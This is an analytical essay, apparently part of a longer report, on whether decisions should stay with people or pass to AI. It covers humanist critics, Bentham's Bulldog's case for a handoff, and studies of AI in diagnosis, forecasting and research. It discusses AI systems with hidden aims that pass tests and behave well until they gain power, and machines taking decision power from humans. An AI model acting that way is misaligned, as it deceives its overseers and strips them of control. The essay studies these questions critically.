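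### Making oneself through choice

In *The AI Mirror* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues for keeping some decisions in human hands because making them shapes who people become. She draws on the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea that human beings have no fixed nature and must make themselves through their choices. She compares AI systems to mirrors because they learn from records of what people have already done. People who let such systems choose for them would tend to repeat old patterns rather than become something else.

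Chang also thinks people shape themselves by choosing, but she focuses on commitment to options that are on a par. Vallor's argument extends to choices that have a best answer. In earlier work, Vallor warned of moral deskilling, in which people who no longer have to make moral decisions lose the ability to make them well. A son who works out how to care for his dying mother may become more patient and perceptive, even if a machine could have given him a better plan on the first day.

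This account works best for decisions about one's own life. A burglar has no reason to serve an extra year in prison so that his judge can develop her character. Hospitals let trainee surgeons operate under supervision, partly because later patients will need experienced surgeons. Courts could defend human sentencing similarly if they would later need people able to check the machines. But judges would need only enough practice to maintain the skill, which might mean sentencing in a tenth of cases. A machine could also warn a judge when she is about to make a serious mistake.

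### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Humanism gained a prominent supporter in 2026, when Pope Leo XIV devoted an encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, to AI. *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May, and the Vatican released it on 25 May. The signing came 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on the condition of industrial workers.

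The Oxford philosopher Edward Harcourt welcomed it that June in *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*. He says Leo defends the dignity of work, asks for clear rules about who is liable when AI does harm, and wants to strengthen each person's "interior freedom". Harcourt connects this last aim with the danger that people's practical judgement will wither if they defer to AI too much, even where a person formally approves every decision. Leo also warns that making AI more moral is not enough if a few people determine its morality, and calls for an ethical code based on shared standards of justice. Harcourt is less keen on the code because people can agree on something bad. He would rather have many different systems, so that no one set of voices drowns out the others.

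Harcourt disagrees with Leo mainly about the foundation of human dignity. Leo teaches that human beings have a special dignity because God created them in his image. Readers who don't believe this might conclude that people are only a kind of machine, and then wonder what claim they would have against a more powerful one. Harcourt thinks they don't have to choose between these views. He draws on the philosopher Cora Diamond, who observed that people don't regard one another as food. If the only thing wrong with eating people were the killing, it would be fine to eat those who had died of natural causes, which hardly anyone believes. People also give one another names rather than numbers, treat the dead with solemnity, and know that everyone they meet was born and will die. None of these responses depends on a belief about God, and Harcourt thinks religions and ethical theories are different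 attempts to make sense of them.

This shows that atheists can treat people as special without being inconsistent. It doesn't show that they are right to, since people also respond more warmly to their own nation than to others, and that doesn't show that foreigners matter less. People can respond this way to machines too, as Weizenbaum found when his secretary wanted to be alone with ELIZA. People's dignity also doesn't imply that people must make the decisions. A cancer patient has as much dignity as a burglar, yet few humanists would object if a program read the patient's scan. Harcourt's readers would still need to appeal to something like answerability or reciprocity to argue from dignity that a judge must be human.

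### Whether humanism favours one species

The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the term "speciesism" in the 1970s to describe giving an animal's suffering less weight because the animal isn't human. Critics could bring a similar charge against humanists. If a machine were as wise and fair as the best judge, refusing to let it decide cases because it wasn't human might seem no better than refusing to let a woman do so because of her sex.

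The main humanist arguments concern what a judge can do. Tasioulas bases human dignity largely on rational capacities. He accepts that animals may have a dignity of their own, and says that general-purpose AI, if it ever arrived, would make the question of non-human dignity more pressing. A machine that could really take responsibility for a sentence it imposed would meet his demand for answerability. Susienka doubts that any machine will take such responsibility, and adds that even if one did, people might be wrong to hand over duties they owe to one another.

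Arguments that rely on capacities face a problem, because some people lack them. A man with advanced dementia can't reflect on his reasons or answer for what he does, yet humanists don't think he deserves less respect. Harcourt can explain why, since he thinks people matter to one another in ways that don't depend on their mental powers. But his explanation relies on responses that he describes as part of the biology of the species. He can say that people are special *to one another*, much as parents can put their own children first without believing that other children are worth less. Tasioulas's argument about mercy needs the same kind of defence, because even a fully responsible machine would not share the human condition.

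The comparison with excluding women also assumes that machines have something to lose. A woman barred from serving as a judge loses a career and her equal standing as a citizen. As long as machines have no interests, excluding them does not wrong them, and the burglars who would have received fairer sentences from machines are the ones with grounds for complaint. If machines did come to have interests and could answer for their decisions, humanists who base their case on capacities would have to admit them as judges. Those who base it on a shared human life could still refuse, but they would have to explain how this differs from other exclusions based on birth.

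## The case for handing high-stakes decisions to machines

Humanists accept that keeping people in charge may lead to some extra mistakes. Advocates of a handoff think the harm from these mistakes will become far too great as technology grows more powerful. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes this argument at length. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who writes about ethics and was a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought.

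He argues that AI systems should make most high-stakes decisions and that they should be morally reflective, meaning that they consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. Someone could accept one claim without the other. For example, they might want machines to govern but keep to the values that people hold today, which he thinks would be a disaster.

### Why hand over decisions at all

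The argument runs roughly as follows:

- AI systems could come to exceed people in virtue, intellect and speed.
- People often make grave moral errors, and powerful technology makes such errors much more costly.
- Systems that reflect carefully on morality would make fewer of them.
- So once such systems exist and people have good evidence that they are safe, they should make most high-stakes decisions.

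Evolution shaped people to reproduce, whereas engineers can try to make a system honest and compassionate. Bentham's Bulldog therefore sees no reason to think there is a low limit on how virtuous machines could be. He already finds chatbots more reasonable than most people, and suspects that if Anthropic's Claude were coherent enough for the job, he would prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. But conversation is weak evidence of virtue, because a language model that can explain why cheating is wrong may still cheat at chess.

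Intellect and speed matter because he expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, to bring difficult decisions in quick succession. Governments might have to divide up resources in space, or respond to a weapon that a small group could build, before anyone had time to understand the problem.

The history of moral error is the most persuasive part of the case. Nearly every past society practised some form of oppression that its members thought normal, and ours is probably not the first to avoid serious error. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that people today wrongly ignore the suffering of wild animals, and he fears that they will mistreat conscious minds that would run on computers. Nobody knows whether such minds are possible, but even a small chance matters because people could create so many of them.

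People might also lose most of what is valuable without being cruel to anyone. Philosophers disagree, for instance, about what makes one population better than another. Totalists add up everyone's welfare, while critical-level theorists think that adding a life makes things better only if its welfare is above some threshold. Suppose one future contains 1,000 people with a welfare of 50 each, and another contains 100,000 people with a welfare of 5 each. Totalists score these futures at 50,000 and 500,000, so they prefer the second. With a threshold of 10, critical-level theorists score the first at 1,000 × (50 − 10) = 40,000 and the second at 100,000 × (5 − 10) = −500,000, so they consider the second worse than an empty universe, which scores 0.

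If one of these theories is true, Bentham's Bulldog hopes that reflective systems would discover which. If there is no moral truth, he wants them to act like a parliament that gives each theory seats in proportion to the support it would have after ideal reflection. He guesses that a future run on this compromise would have less than 10% of the value of the best one. He also guesses that a future nobody steered by moral values, which he expects if people stay in charge, would have less than 10% of that, or under 1% of the best. He gives reasons for pessimism about human rule but no way to measure these fractions.

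Under a more cautious plan, machines would advise and people would decide. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this for a time, but thinks that people would act on the advice they disliked least and keep the errors they were most attached to. The same writer compares giving people a veto over wiser machines to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The comparison is apt if machines are wiser, but chess results show who the better player is, and no such result will show whether the totalists were right.

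### Six preconditions

Bentham's Bulldog lists six conditions that a system should meet before people hand high-stakes decisions to it, and he does not propose handing them to today's systems. People can check some of these conditions much better than others.

| Precondition | What it demands | What people can check now |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the system has no hidden aims | Bad behaviour can show that a system fails, but good behaviour can't prove that it passes |
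| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in moral truth and great skill in looking for it | Philosophers can grade its arguments, at least up to a little above their own level |
| No lock-in | Willingness to revise its values in response to new evidence | Testers can see whether good arguments change its answers, but not whether it would stay open-minded once in power |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons | Testers can put the same choice in different words and on different days |
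| Intelligence | Enough ability for the decisions it will make | Researchers can measure ability at tasks with checkable results |
| Testing | Success in lower-stakes work, such as running a company, then a period of deciding important matters together with people | Companies can start trials now, but no trial reproduces the rarest and most important decisions |

He says present systems fail at least two of the six. They lack stable preferences, and in a sequel, *Can AI do philosophy?*, he ranks their philosophical answers above those of most undergraduates but below those of doctoral students. He thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. Even if they can't, he expects machines to get closer to the answers than people do.

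The sequel describes two ways to develop philosophical skill beyond the human level. In one, philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and engineers use the grades to improve the systems. Each improved generation then grades the next. This relies on graders recognising better philosophy than they can produce. People seem able to do this, since they can admire a great philosopher without being one. However, a small bias in the first graders could persist or grow at each step.

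The researcher Carl Shulman proposed the other method, in which engineers would build several systems that reason differently, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as forecasting and physics, and then ask the best performer about ethics. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the best way to reason about physics might not be the best way to reason about morality. A system with excellent methods could still go wrong if it started from bad moral intuitions.

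Both methods have trouble with surprising answers. A reader on Forethought's website asked why a system aligned with human values would ever endorse a morality that differed from them. Bentham's Bulldog wants builders to direct the system towards whatever is objectively right, so it could disagree with people and still do what its builders intended. But if it told them that nearly everyone was wrong about something important, the builders would struggle to tell whether it had made a moral discovery or was faulty. If they rejected every system that gave such answers, they might keep only those that shared their own errors. His podcast interview with Forethought also covers this danger.

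### Disenfranchisement

A handoff would take important decisions away from nearly everyone. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human rule might disenfranchise far more beings. If digital minds come to outnumber people and have interests of their own, denying them political rights would exclude most of the population. He thinks giving them rights is also one way a handoff could happen. With 99 digital citizens for every human, people would have 1% of the vote.

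This reply depends on whether machines can have interests, which is a separate dispute. It also creates an incentive to manufacture voters. One of Forethought's readers objected that powerful companies and governments could create huge numbers of digital minds that would vote as their owners wished. Bentham's Bulldog answered that minds under their owners' control would not be the virtuous ones he had in mind. The reader replied that an owner could build virtuous minds to win people's trust and alter them after the handoff. The essay proposes either an international project to build the systems or a rule that leading systems from rival companies must agree on a plan before anyone hands over power. The rule would make it harder for one company to cheat, but would not stop an owner from altering the systems later.

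Bentham's Bulldog also doubts that people have a right to take part in every important decision. Voters already leave most decisions to elected representatives, children can't vote, and nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer must help decide which treatments to develop. But voters can remove their representatives, and children can vote once they grow up. A handoff would resemble these cases only if people could take power back. He wants an early handoff to include a legal way to do so, though a law would do little to restrain systems that could ignore it.

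As a compromise, people could keep the solar system while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of the universe. Most people have no plans for distant galaxies, so they might lose little they care about.

### Values that people would not recognise

Some people may not want to live by the moral truth if it turns out to be strange. Bentham's Bulldog points out that human values will change greatly over long periods anyway, unless somebody fixes them in place. Few people would want to live under values that the ancient Egyptians had locked in. If values will change, he would rather have reflection guide the change than let the values that spread most easily prevail.

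He also argues that people have reason to do what they would want to do if they knew more. Someone about to drink from a glass has a reason to stop if the liquid is poisonous, even if they don't know that. Hume would have agreed about this case, because the drinker already wants to stay alive and is only mistaken about the means. It is harder to show that people have reason to adopt a new goal just because a wiser version of them would have it. A person who loves a local woodland may care about that particular woodland rather than whatever turns out to be best.

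Bentham's Bulldog replies that if something is objectively worth caring about, people ought to care about it, whatever they want now. This helps only if such values exist. If they don't, he wants the machines to pursue an improved compromise between human values. That should be less alien, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as an improvement.

### Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference

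Bostrom (2003) argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that if people can answer ethical questions by reasoning and weighing evidence, a superintelligence could answer them better. People could then delegate many investigations and decisions to it. For example, if they didn't know how to compare two outcomes, they could ask what they would have concluded after thinking for a very long time with better memories and greater intelligence.

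In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed the principle of epistemic deference. The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* defines it as a rule of thumb that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than people's.

The principle is about what to believe, so it doesn't establish that machines should have the power to decide. A patient can believe everything a surgeon says about an operation and still refuse it. To argue from the principle to a handoff, Bentham's Bulldog must also claim that people won't do what is right even when they know what it is. His example is people who conclude that eating meat is wrong but keep eating it. The principle also leaves open whether people should set aside their own reasons altogether, which is the question of preemption.

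Bostrom also warned that a superintelligence might understand morality perfectly and still ignore it, for example if its only goal were to make paperclips. He argued that a system with one clear top goal would generally refuse to change that goal, because changing it would make the goal harder to achieve. This stability is reassuring if the goal is friendly, but it seems to conflict with the precondition that a system should not lock in its values. A system could keep its top goal and still revise its values if that goal were to find out what is right and do it. The builders would still have to get that goal right at the start.

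### Whether better reasoning brings better ends

Building a machine fit to take over high-stakes decisions would be much easier if intelligence by itself led to good ends. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that it does not. Dung explains in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that, according to this thesis, an agent's intelligence places no limits on what it wants for its own sake. The thesis fits Hume's view of reason, whereas Kantians expect fully rational agents to come to share certain moral ends.

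In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) challenge the Humean side by arguing that people who fear superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. When these people predict that machines will surpass humans at everything, they mean general intelligence, but when they say that an intelligent machine could have any goal, they mean only skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. Dung notes Müller and Cannon's point that people can ask whether their own goals are reasonable. A machine that surpassed people at everything should be able to ask this too.

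But a machine that can question its goals might not adopt better ones. *Machines and Moral Judgment*, published by AI Impacts, describes moral reasoning as stepping back from one's motives and choosing whether to act on them, and adds that agents may still choose wrongly. A machine built to make paperclips might ask whether they are worth making and conclude, by its own standards, that they are.

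Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, want engineers to build machines that assess whether goals are worth pursuing. They object to Stuart Russell's proposal for machines that try to work out what people want while remaining uncertain about it, because people sometimes want bad or pointless things. They say that a machine that pursued pointless goals would not really be intelligent, however efficient it was. That may be a good reason to change how engineers use the word "intelligent", but a machine that turned everything into paperclips would be just as dangerous if engineers stopped calling it intelligent.

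The case for a handoff can survive if Hume is right that intelligence alone doesn't produce a concern for morality, because builders could try to give a machine that concern. If Kant is right, the concern might come with the intelligence. The philosopher Tim Mulgan argues in *What might superintelligences value?*, an essay for Oxford University Press, that this would not make people safe. Superintelligences trying to understand the universe might discover some cosmic purpose and freely adopt it, and human beings might have no place in it. Even machines designed to be friendly could decide that people don't matter. Trying to make them friendly might leave people worse off, since Mulgan thinks that only rational agents could be reliably friendly, and those are the agents that would converge on such a purpose.

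The danger depends on which moral theory the machines converge on. Kant's moral law would protect people, because it forbids treating any rational being merely as a means, but some other moral theories would not. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Häggström, 2014) discusses Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that finds that the right act is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. It might turn all the matter it could reach into computers that generated pleasure as efficiently as possible. Everyone would probably die, because human brains are not the most efficient way to generate pleasure.

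Bostrom suggested setting aside the Milky Way for people and leaving about a hundred billion other galaxies to the machines. He thought that someone could choose this and still place great weight on morality. Häggström shares Bostrom's preference but denies that it takes morality seriously, because the choice affects only the Milky Way, where perhaps 10²⁴ beings would flourish instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He compares pointing to the other galaxies to excusing a murder on the ground that billions of people are still alive.

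The plan to let people keep the solar system faces the same objection on a smaller scale. Bentham's Bulldog admits that it might allow serious moral errors there, but thinks good values everywhere else would make that worthwhile. The plan is also hard to reconcile with the demand that machines keep revising their values. People would be safe only if the machines kept the agreement even after concluding that it was wrong, so at least one of the machines' commitments would have to be exempt from revision.

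### Autonomy and safety

Huw Price and Karina Vold, philosophers at Cambridge, reach a similar idea by arguing from safety. People treat strangers and animals badly, so a powerful machine that copied human conduct would be dangerous. They therefore want machines to be morally better than people, which raises two problems. The "getting started" problem is that people must tell the machines what to look for even though they disagree about it. The "destination" problem is that people who defer to moral guides may lose their autonomy.

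Price and Vold point out that when a hospital uses AI to allocate resources, somebody already has to specify the system's goals, and senior doctors lose some of their discretion. The system might still be fairer and more efficient than the staff. Losing freedom can be progress, as it was when people lost the freedom to keep slaves. But a machine might also stop people from favouring their own communities, perhaps without their noticing. Price and Vold ask whether people want to live in a "well-curated moral zoo". They don't say how much autonomy people should give up for safety, but they think that giving machines general intelligence will mean giving them moral authority too.

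Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* draws a stronger objection from Adam Smith. Smith thought that people judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. Someone who asks a machine for the verdict doesn't practise making that judgement, which is also Vallor's worry about moral deskilling. When a child asks why he can't take a toy from a friend who has two, a chatbot may give a clearer answer than his father, but both father and son learn something from the father's attempt.

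This objection applies more to consulting machines about everything than to the handoff Bentham's Bulldog proposes. Machines could decide what to do with distant galaxies while parents went on explaining fairness to their children. A more relevant objection is Smith's attack on the "man of system", who arranges people like chess pieces and forgets that they have wills of their own. A government of machines could make the same mistake, although Bentham's Bulldog says wise machines would know when to leave people alone.

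Cosmos Institute finds an internal problem in *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude*. Some who favour deferring to AI say that people have almost no idea what the best futures would look like. If so, the institute argues, they can't be confident that a machine should maximise expected value either. A reflective machine could choose a different rule. But Bentham's Bulldog relies on something like expected value when he says that a chance of benefiting vast numbers of digital minds outweighs the harm of disenfranchising people.

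### A humble superintelligence

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) thinks that even a superintelligence should often refrain from doing what it thinks best. In *Humble Superintelligence*, he recommends designing it to be humble, cautious and multilateral, so that it takes seriously the chance that those who disagree with it are right, tries small steps before large ones, and seeks support from people and other AI systems before acting. It could be humble even if it knew far more than people do, just as a professor who knows far more about Kant than the students can still admit that a student may be right about a passage.

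Schwitzgebel's main argument concerns agents who each do whatever they calculate to be best. If any one of 100 such agents can bring about a change, it will happen even when 99 of them think it a mistake, as long as the other one favours it. The risk of a mistaken change grows with the number of agents, even if each one is usually right. He adds that when several superintelligences react to one another, perhaps none of them can foresee the results.

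A system of this kind would be much safer to put in charge, but it would do less of what Bentham's Bulldog wants from a handoff, which is to make the moral changes that people resist. A machine that waited for approval might never make them. In a slave-owning society, it might have spent decades seeking the support of slave owners. Schwitzgebel's approach makes most sense when a mistaken change would be hard to reverse and waiting would do little harm, but waiting would have done great harm to the slaves.

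### If nobody can tell which systems qualify

When a reader asked how anyone could trust an AI that had never faced pain or extinction, Bentham's Bulldog replied that people should hand over power only if they had guarantees. But the available tests may never provide those guarantees.

Suppose 10 of 100 candidate systems meet all six preconditions. The tests pass 9 of these, but they also pass 18 of the 90 unsuitable systems, because those 18 have learned to give the answers testers want. A system that passes has only a one-in-three chance of being suitable (9 out of 27). Longer trials would help, but slowly. A system that made a disastrous decision 3 times in 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 trials without one. A system with hidden aims might behave perfectly until it had real power.

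Whether one chance in three is good enough depends on how bad a failed handoff would be. On a scale where the best future is worth 1, Bentham's Bulldog values a future run by people at 0.01 at most. If a failed handoff is worth 0, handing over power has an expected value of about 0.33, and it would beat human rule even with a 2% chance of success. So if people had to choose now or never, his figures would make the preconditions almost unnecessary. If a failed handoff could be as bad as the best future is good, it is worth −1, and the expected value falls to 1/3 − 2/3, or about −0.33. Someone who thinks a future run by people would be half as good as the best should refuse the handoff even if failure is worth 0.

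People could also postpone the choice. If twenty more years of research could raise the chance of picking a suitable system from one in three to nine in ten, waiting would be better on any of these figures, as long as people survived the wait and could still hand over power afterwards. Bentham's Bulldog also advises waiting for strong evidence of alignment unless the alternative is worse. He worries that measures to prevent a handoff now could prevent it permanently, and that events may move too fast for people to manage. Those are reasons to speed up the research, but they don't make an untested system more likely to be suitable.

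Requiring several systems to agree would help only if they made different mistakes. If three systems each had a 10% chance of choosing a terrible plan, and their errors were unrelated, all three would choose one only once in 1,000 times. But if they had learned the same error from the same human writing, they could all do so once in 10 times.

A partial handoff needs less certainty. A health service could let a system allocate beds and take the job back if patients did worse. Officials could extend its powers as its record improved. But this works only where people can see mistakes and undo them. Bentham's Bulldog most wants machines in charge of decisions such as how to divide up the galaxies, which nobody could test in a trial.

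## How machines compare where results can be checked

Many everyday decisions have results that people can check. Doctors usually learn what was wrong with a patient, and forecasters learn whether an event happened, so researchers in both fields can compare AI systems with experts. Unlike the formulas that have matched or beaten experts since the 1950s, these systems read ordinary text and pick out the relevant facts themselves. Researchers have done much less to test whether a system can run a project that lasts days or weeks.

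### Diagnosis from hospital records

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest comparisons of a language model with doctors. Its six experiments used OpenAI's o1 models, which date from late 2024. Five tested an early version, o1-preview, on written cases. The sixth tested the full o1 model on the records of 76 real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

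The researchers took each patient's record as it stood at three stages of the visit. At each stage, o1 and two senior doctors listed up to five likely diagnoses. Two other doctors, who had worked out the final diagnosis from the full record and later visits, scored every list from 0 to 5. The table shows how often a list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
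|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, when a nurse decides how urgent the case is | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor has seen the patient | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients, against 42 and 38 for the two doctors. By admission, it was only two patients ahead of the better doctor, and its lead was no longer statistically significant. Each accuracy rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The doctors' rates differed by as much as 9 percentage points, so with a different pair the gap between o1 and the doctors might have disappeared or grown.

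Graders who knew which lists came from a machine might have marked them differently. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes how the researchers reduced every answer to a plain list of diseases with the abbreviations spelled out. When asked to guess the source of each list, one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. The first grader apparently guessed right for about 15% of the lists and wrong for only about 1%, so some lists did reveal their source. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap at triage. Before discussing their differences, the graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists, which suggests that "very close" is partly a matter of opinion.

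People had already done much of the work before o1 saw a record. By the second stage the record included the emergency doctor's findings and reasoning, and by the third it included the admitting team's assessment and plan. In an interview for *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, said that models are good at using information a doctor has gathered, or at collecting it by talking to the patient. He said they are bad at the rest of the investigation, such as examining the patient, noticing hesitation in a voice or phoning other people who might know something. Rodman also doubts that a model would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*.

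The hospital had admitted all 76 patients, so the experiment couldn't test o1 on another difficult decision, whether someone is safe to send home. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro objects to the press release's claim that the model did better at "emergency room decisions", since it only offered second opinions. Wei Xing, of the University of Sheffield, adds that the paper doesn't report which patients the model got wrong. If most of the errors fell on older people or those with unusual symptoms, an average of 67% wouldn't show it.

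### Choosing tests and treatments

Diagnosis is a question of fact, and someone still has to decide what to do about the disease. Brodeur and colleagues tested such decisions with five written cases, each followed by questions about the next steps in care. The median score for o1-preview was 89%. Doctors who had answered the same questions in an earlier study scored 34% with their usual reference materials and 41% with help from GPT-4, an older model that scored 42% on its own.

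This is a very wide gap, but it is hard to interpret. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter responding to the paper, argues that the model's superiority may not fully explain it. Marking schemes that give points for each sensible step, for example, tend to favour long answers. A model can easily list twenty steps, while a busy doctor may write down three and take the rest for granted. In another experiment, o1-preview was not significantly better than doctors at listing "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the ones most dangerous to overlook.

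Accuracy scores also leave out what a plan costs. In a study of 200 cases, the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices (Xi, 2026, *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*). Ordering more tests is an easy way to miss fewer diseases, so some of a model's accuracy may come from spending more.

Higher costs aren't inevitable, however. Microsoft's MAI-DxO imitates a panel of doctors working through a case step by step. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The tests it chose also had a lower estimated cost, according to *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK,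 2026). But the comparison was a simulation, and general physicians would often refer patients with very complex cases to a specialist.

### Later systems and real patients

Models have improved since o1, but many of the newer comparisons still use invented patients or old records. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026) describes two of them. MIRA, an agent that works inside electronic health records, reached the right diagnosis in nearly 88% of cases, against 78% for a panel of physicians. Google's AMIE, a chatbot for medical consultations, did at least as well as 21 primary care doctors at choosing treatments and tests in 100 multi-visit scenarios. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) covers much newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but also uses invented cases.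 It recommends that researchers next run studies in ordinary clinics and measure what happens to patients.

The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* describes 120 simulated video consultations in which doctors played the patients. Google DeepMind's system could correct the way a patient used an inhaler, but experienced doctors did better overall, especially at spotting warning signs and carrying out physical examinations. On a separate set of medication questions, the system answered 73.3% correctly, while primary care doctors with reference books answered 61.3% correctly.

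AMIE has also talked to real patients with urgent problems at a primary care clinic. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), its diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors, although AMIE had only a typed conversation and no medical records. This is better evidence than a simulation, but it concerns the quality of the plans, not the patients' health. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) names Beth Israel Deaconess as Google's partner. Beth Israel Deaconess also supplied the emergency records for o1, so two of the most important results come from one hospital system.

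Another study with real patients compared an AI program's advice with physicians' decisions in 461 urgent-care visits in Los Angeles. UCSF's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality* reports that the two agreed in 56.8% of visits. Where they differed, raters scored the program's advice higher 64% of the time (about 127 visits) and the physician's 36% (about 72 visits). The program followed treatment guidelines more consistently, while physicians coped better when a patient's symptoms changed. A hospital that replaced its physicians with the program would gain in the first group of visits and lose in the second, so the overall result isn't enough to decide whether it should.

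Some studies of real patients measure only how well a machine agrees with experts, so they can't show that it is better than a doctor. In *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic*, Bektaş Aksoy, Günaydın and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots the details and chest X-rays of patients with breathing problems, and counted a diagnosis as correct if at least two of three specialists had agreed on it.

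The largest trial measured patient outcomes, but it tested AI only as an assistant. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that researchers in Kenya randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The AI appeared safe, and any benefit was probably modest. Few treatments failed in either group, so even a very good assistant could have improved the results only slightly.

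### Forecasting

Forecasting contests avoid one problem with medical tests that use published cases, which is that the answers may already be in a model's training data. Nobody knows the answers to a contest's questions when the organisers set them.

The contests also show how quickly AI systems improved during 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models and projected that the models would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its regularly updated test. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means the scores were too close to tell apart statistically. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. AIs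 also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Entrants predicted such things as the price of oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict new data centres. They earned points for being close to the true answer and for getting close early. A simple rule of this kind squares the distance between a forecast and the truth, so that lower scores are better. Suppose an event happens after 100 days. A forecaster who gave it an 80% chance throughout scores 0.2² = 0.04. Another, who said 50% for the first 60 days and 80% for the remaining 40, scores

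0.6 × 0.5² + 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.166

which is about four times as bad, although the two ended up with the same opinion. A program that reads the news every day can therefore beat a person who checks once a month, even if the person is just as good at interpreting what they read.

Luck also affects the results. The AI company Preseen came third in the spring Cup but missed the top five in the summer. The winner was a bot one man built in less than 150 hours, and it beat four start-ups that had raised over $15 million between them. Luck is less likely to explain three AIs in the top five than a single AI winner, but the human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world. Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, compares the results to exhibition matches.

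Telling the Future also argues that AI systems usually have worse judgement than people. They forecast well because they can do work that would take a person too long, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic or calculating how often similar events have happened. People often use judgement instead of doing such work. If this is right, machines can match the results of good human judgement in some fields without having much judgement themselves. This fits Smith's distinction between reckoning and judgement, but it also suggests that reckoning can replace more judgement than its critics expected.

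Ordinary forecasting questions are less useful for decisions than they seem, because someone deciding what to do needs to know what will happen *if* they choose one option rather than another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute think AI is still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions, though they don't yet have good measurements.

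Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. If surgeons operate only on their healthiest patients, a program might correctly predict that people who have the operation live longer than people who don't, even though the operation shortens their lives. A patient needs a forecast of the difference the operation would make. Forecasts over several years are also largely untested, because the Cup covered only four months and good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough.

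### Research projects

Many decisions that people would have to hand over involve managing a task over time as circumstances change. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving AI agents the main questions from two unpublished research papers. One paper was about the personalities that language models can adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model meets data unlike its training data. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

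Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They had searched the literature, run hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault without help. This surprised most of the project's collaborators, who had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The reviewers also thought the agents' initial ideas were much like their own early ones.

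The agents mostly went wrong in deciding what to do with those ideas. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours because of small experiments that could not have shown whether those aims were achievable. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, complained that after a few failed attempts the agent concluded that no approach of that kind could work.

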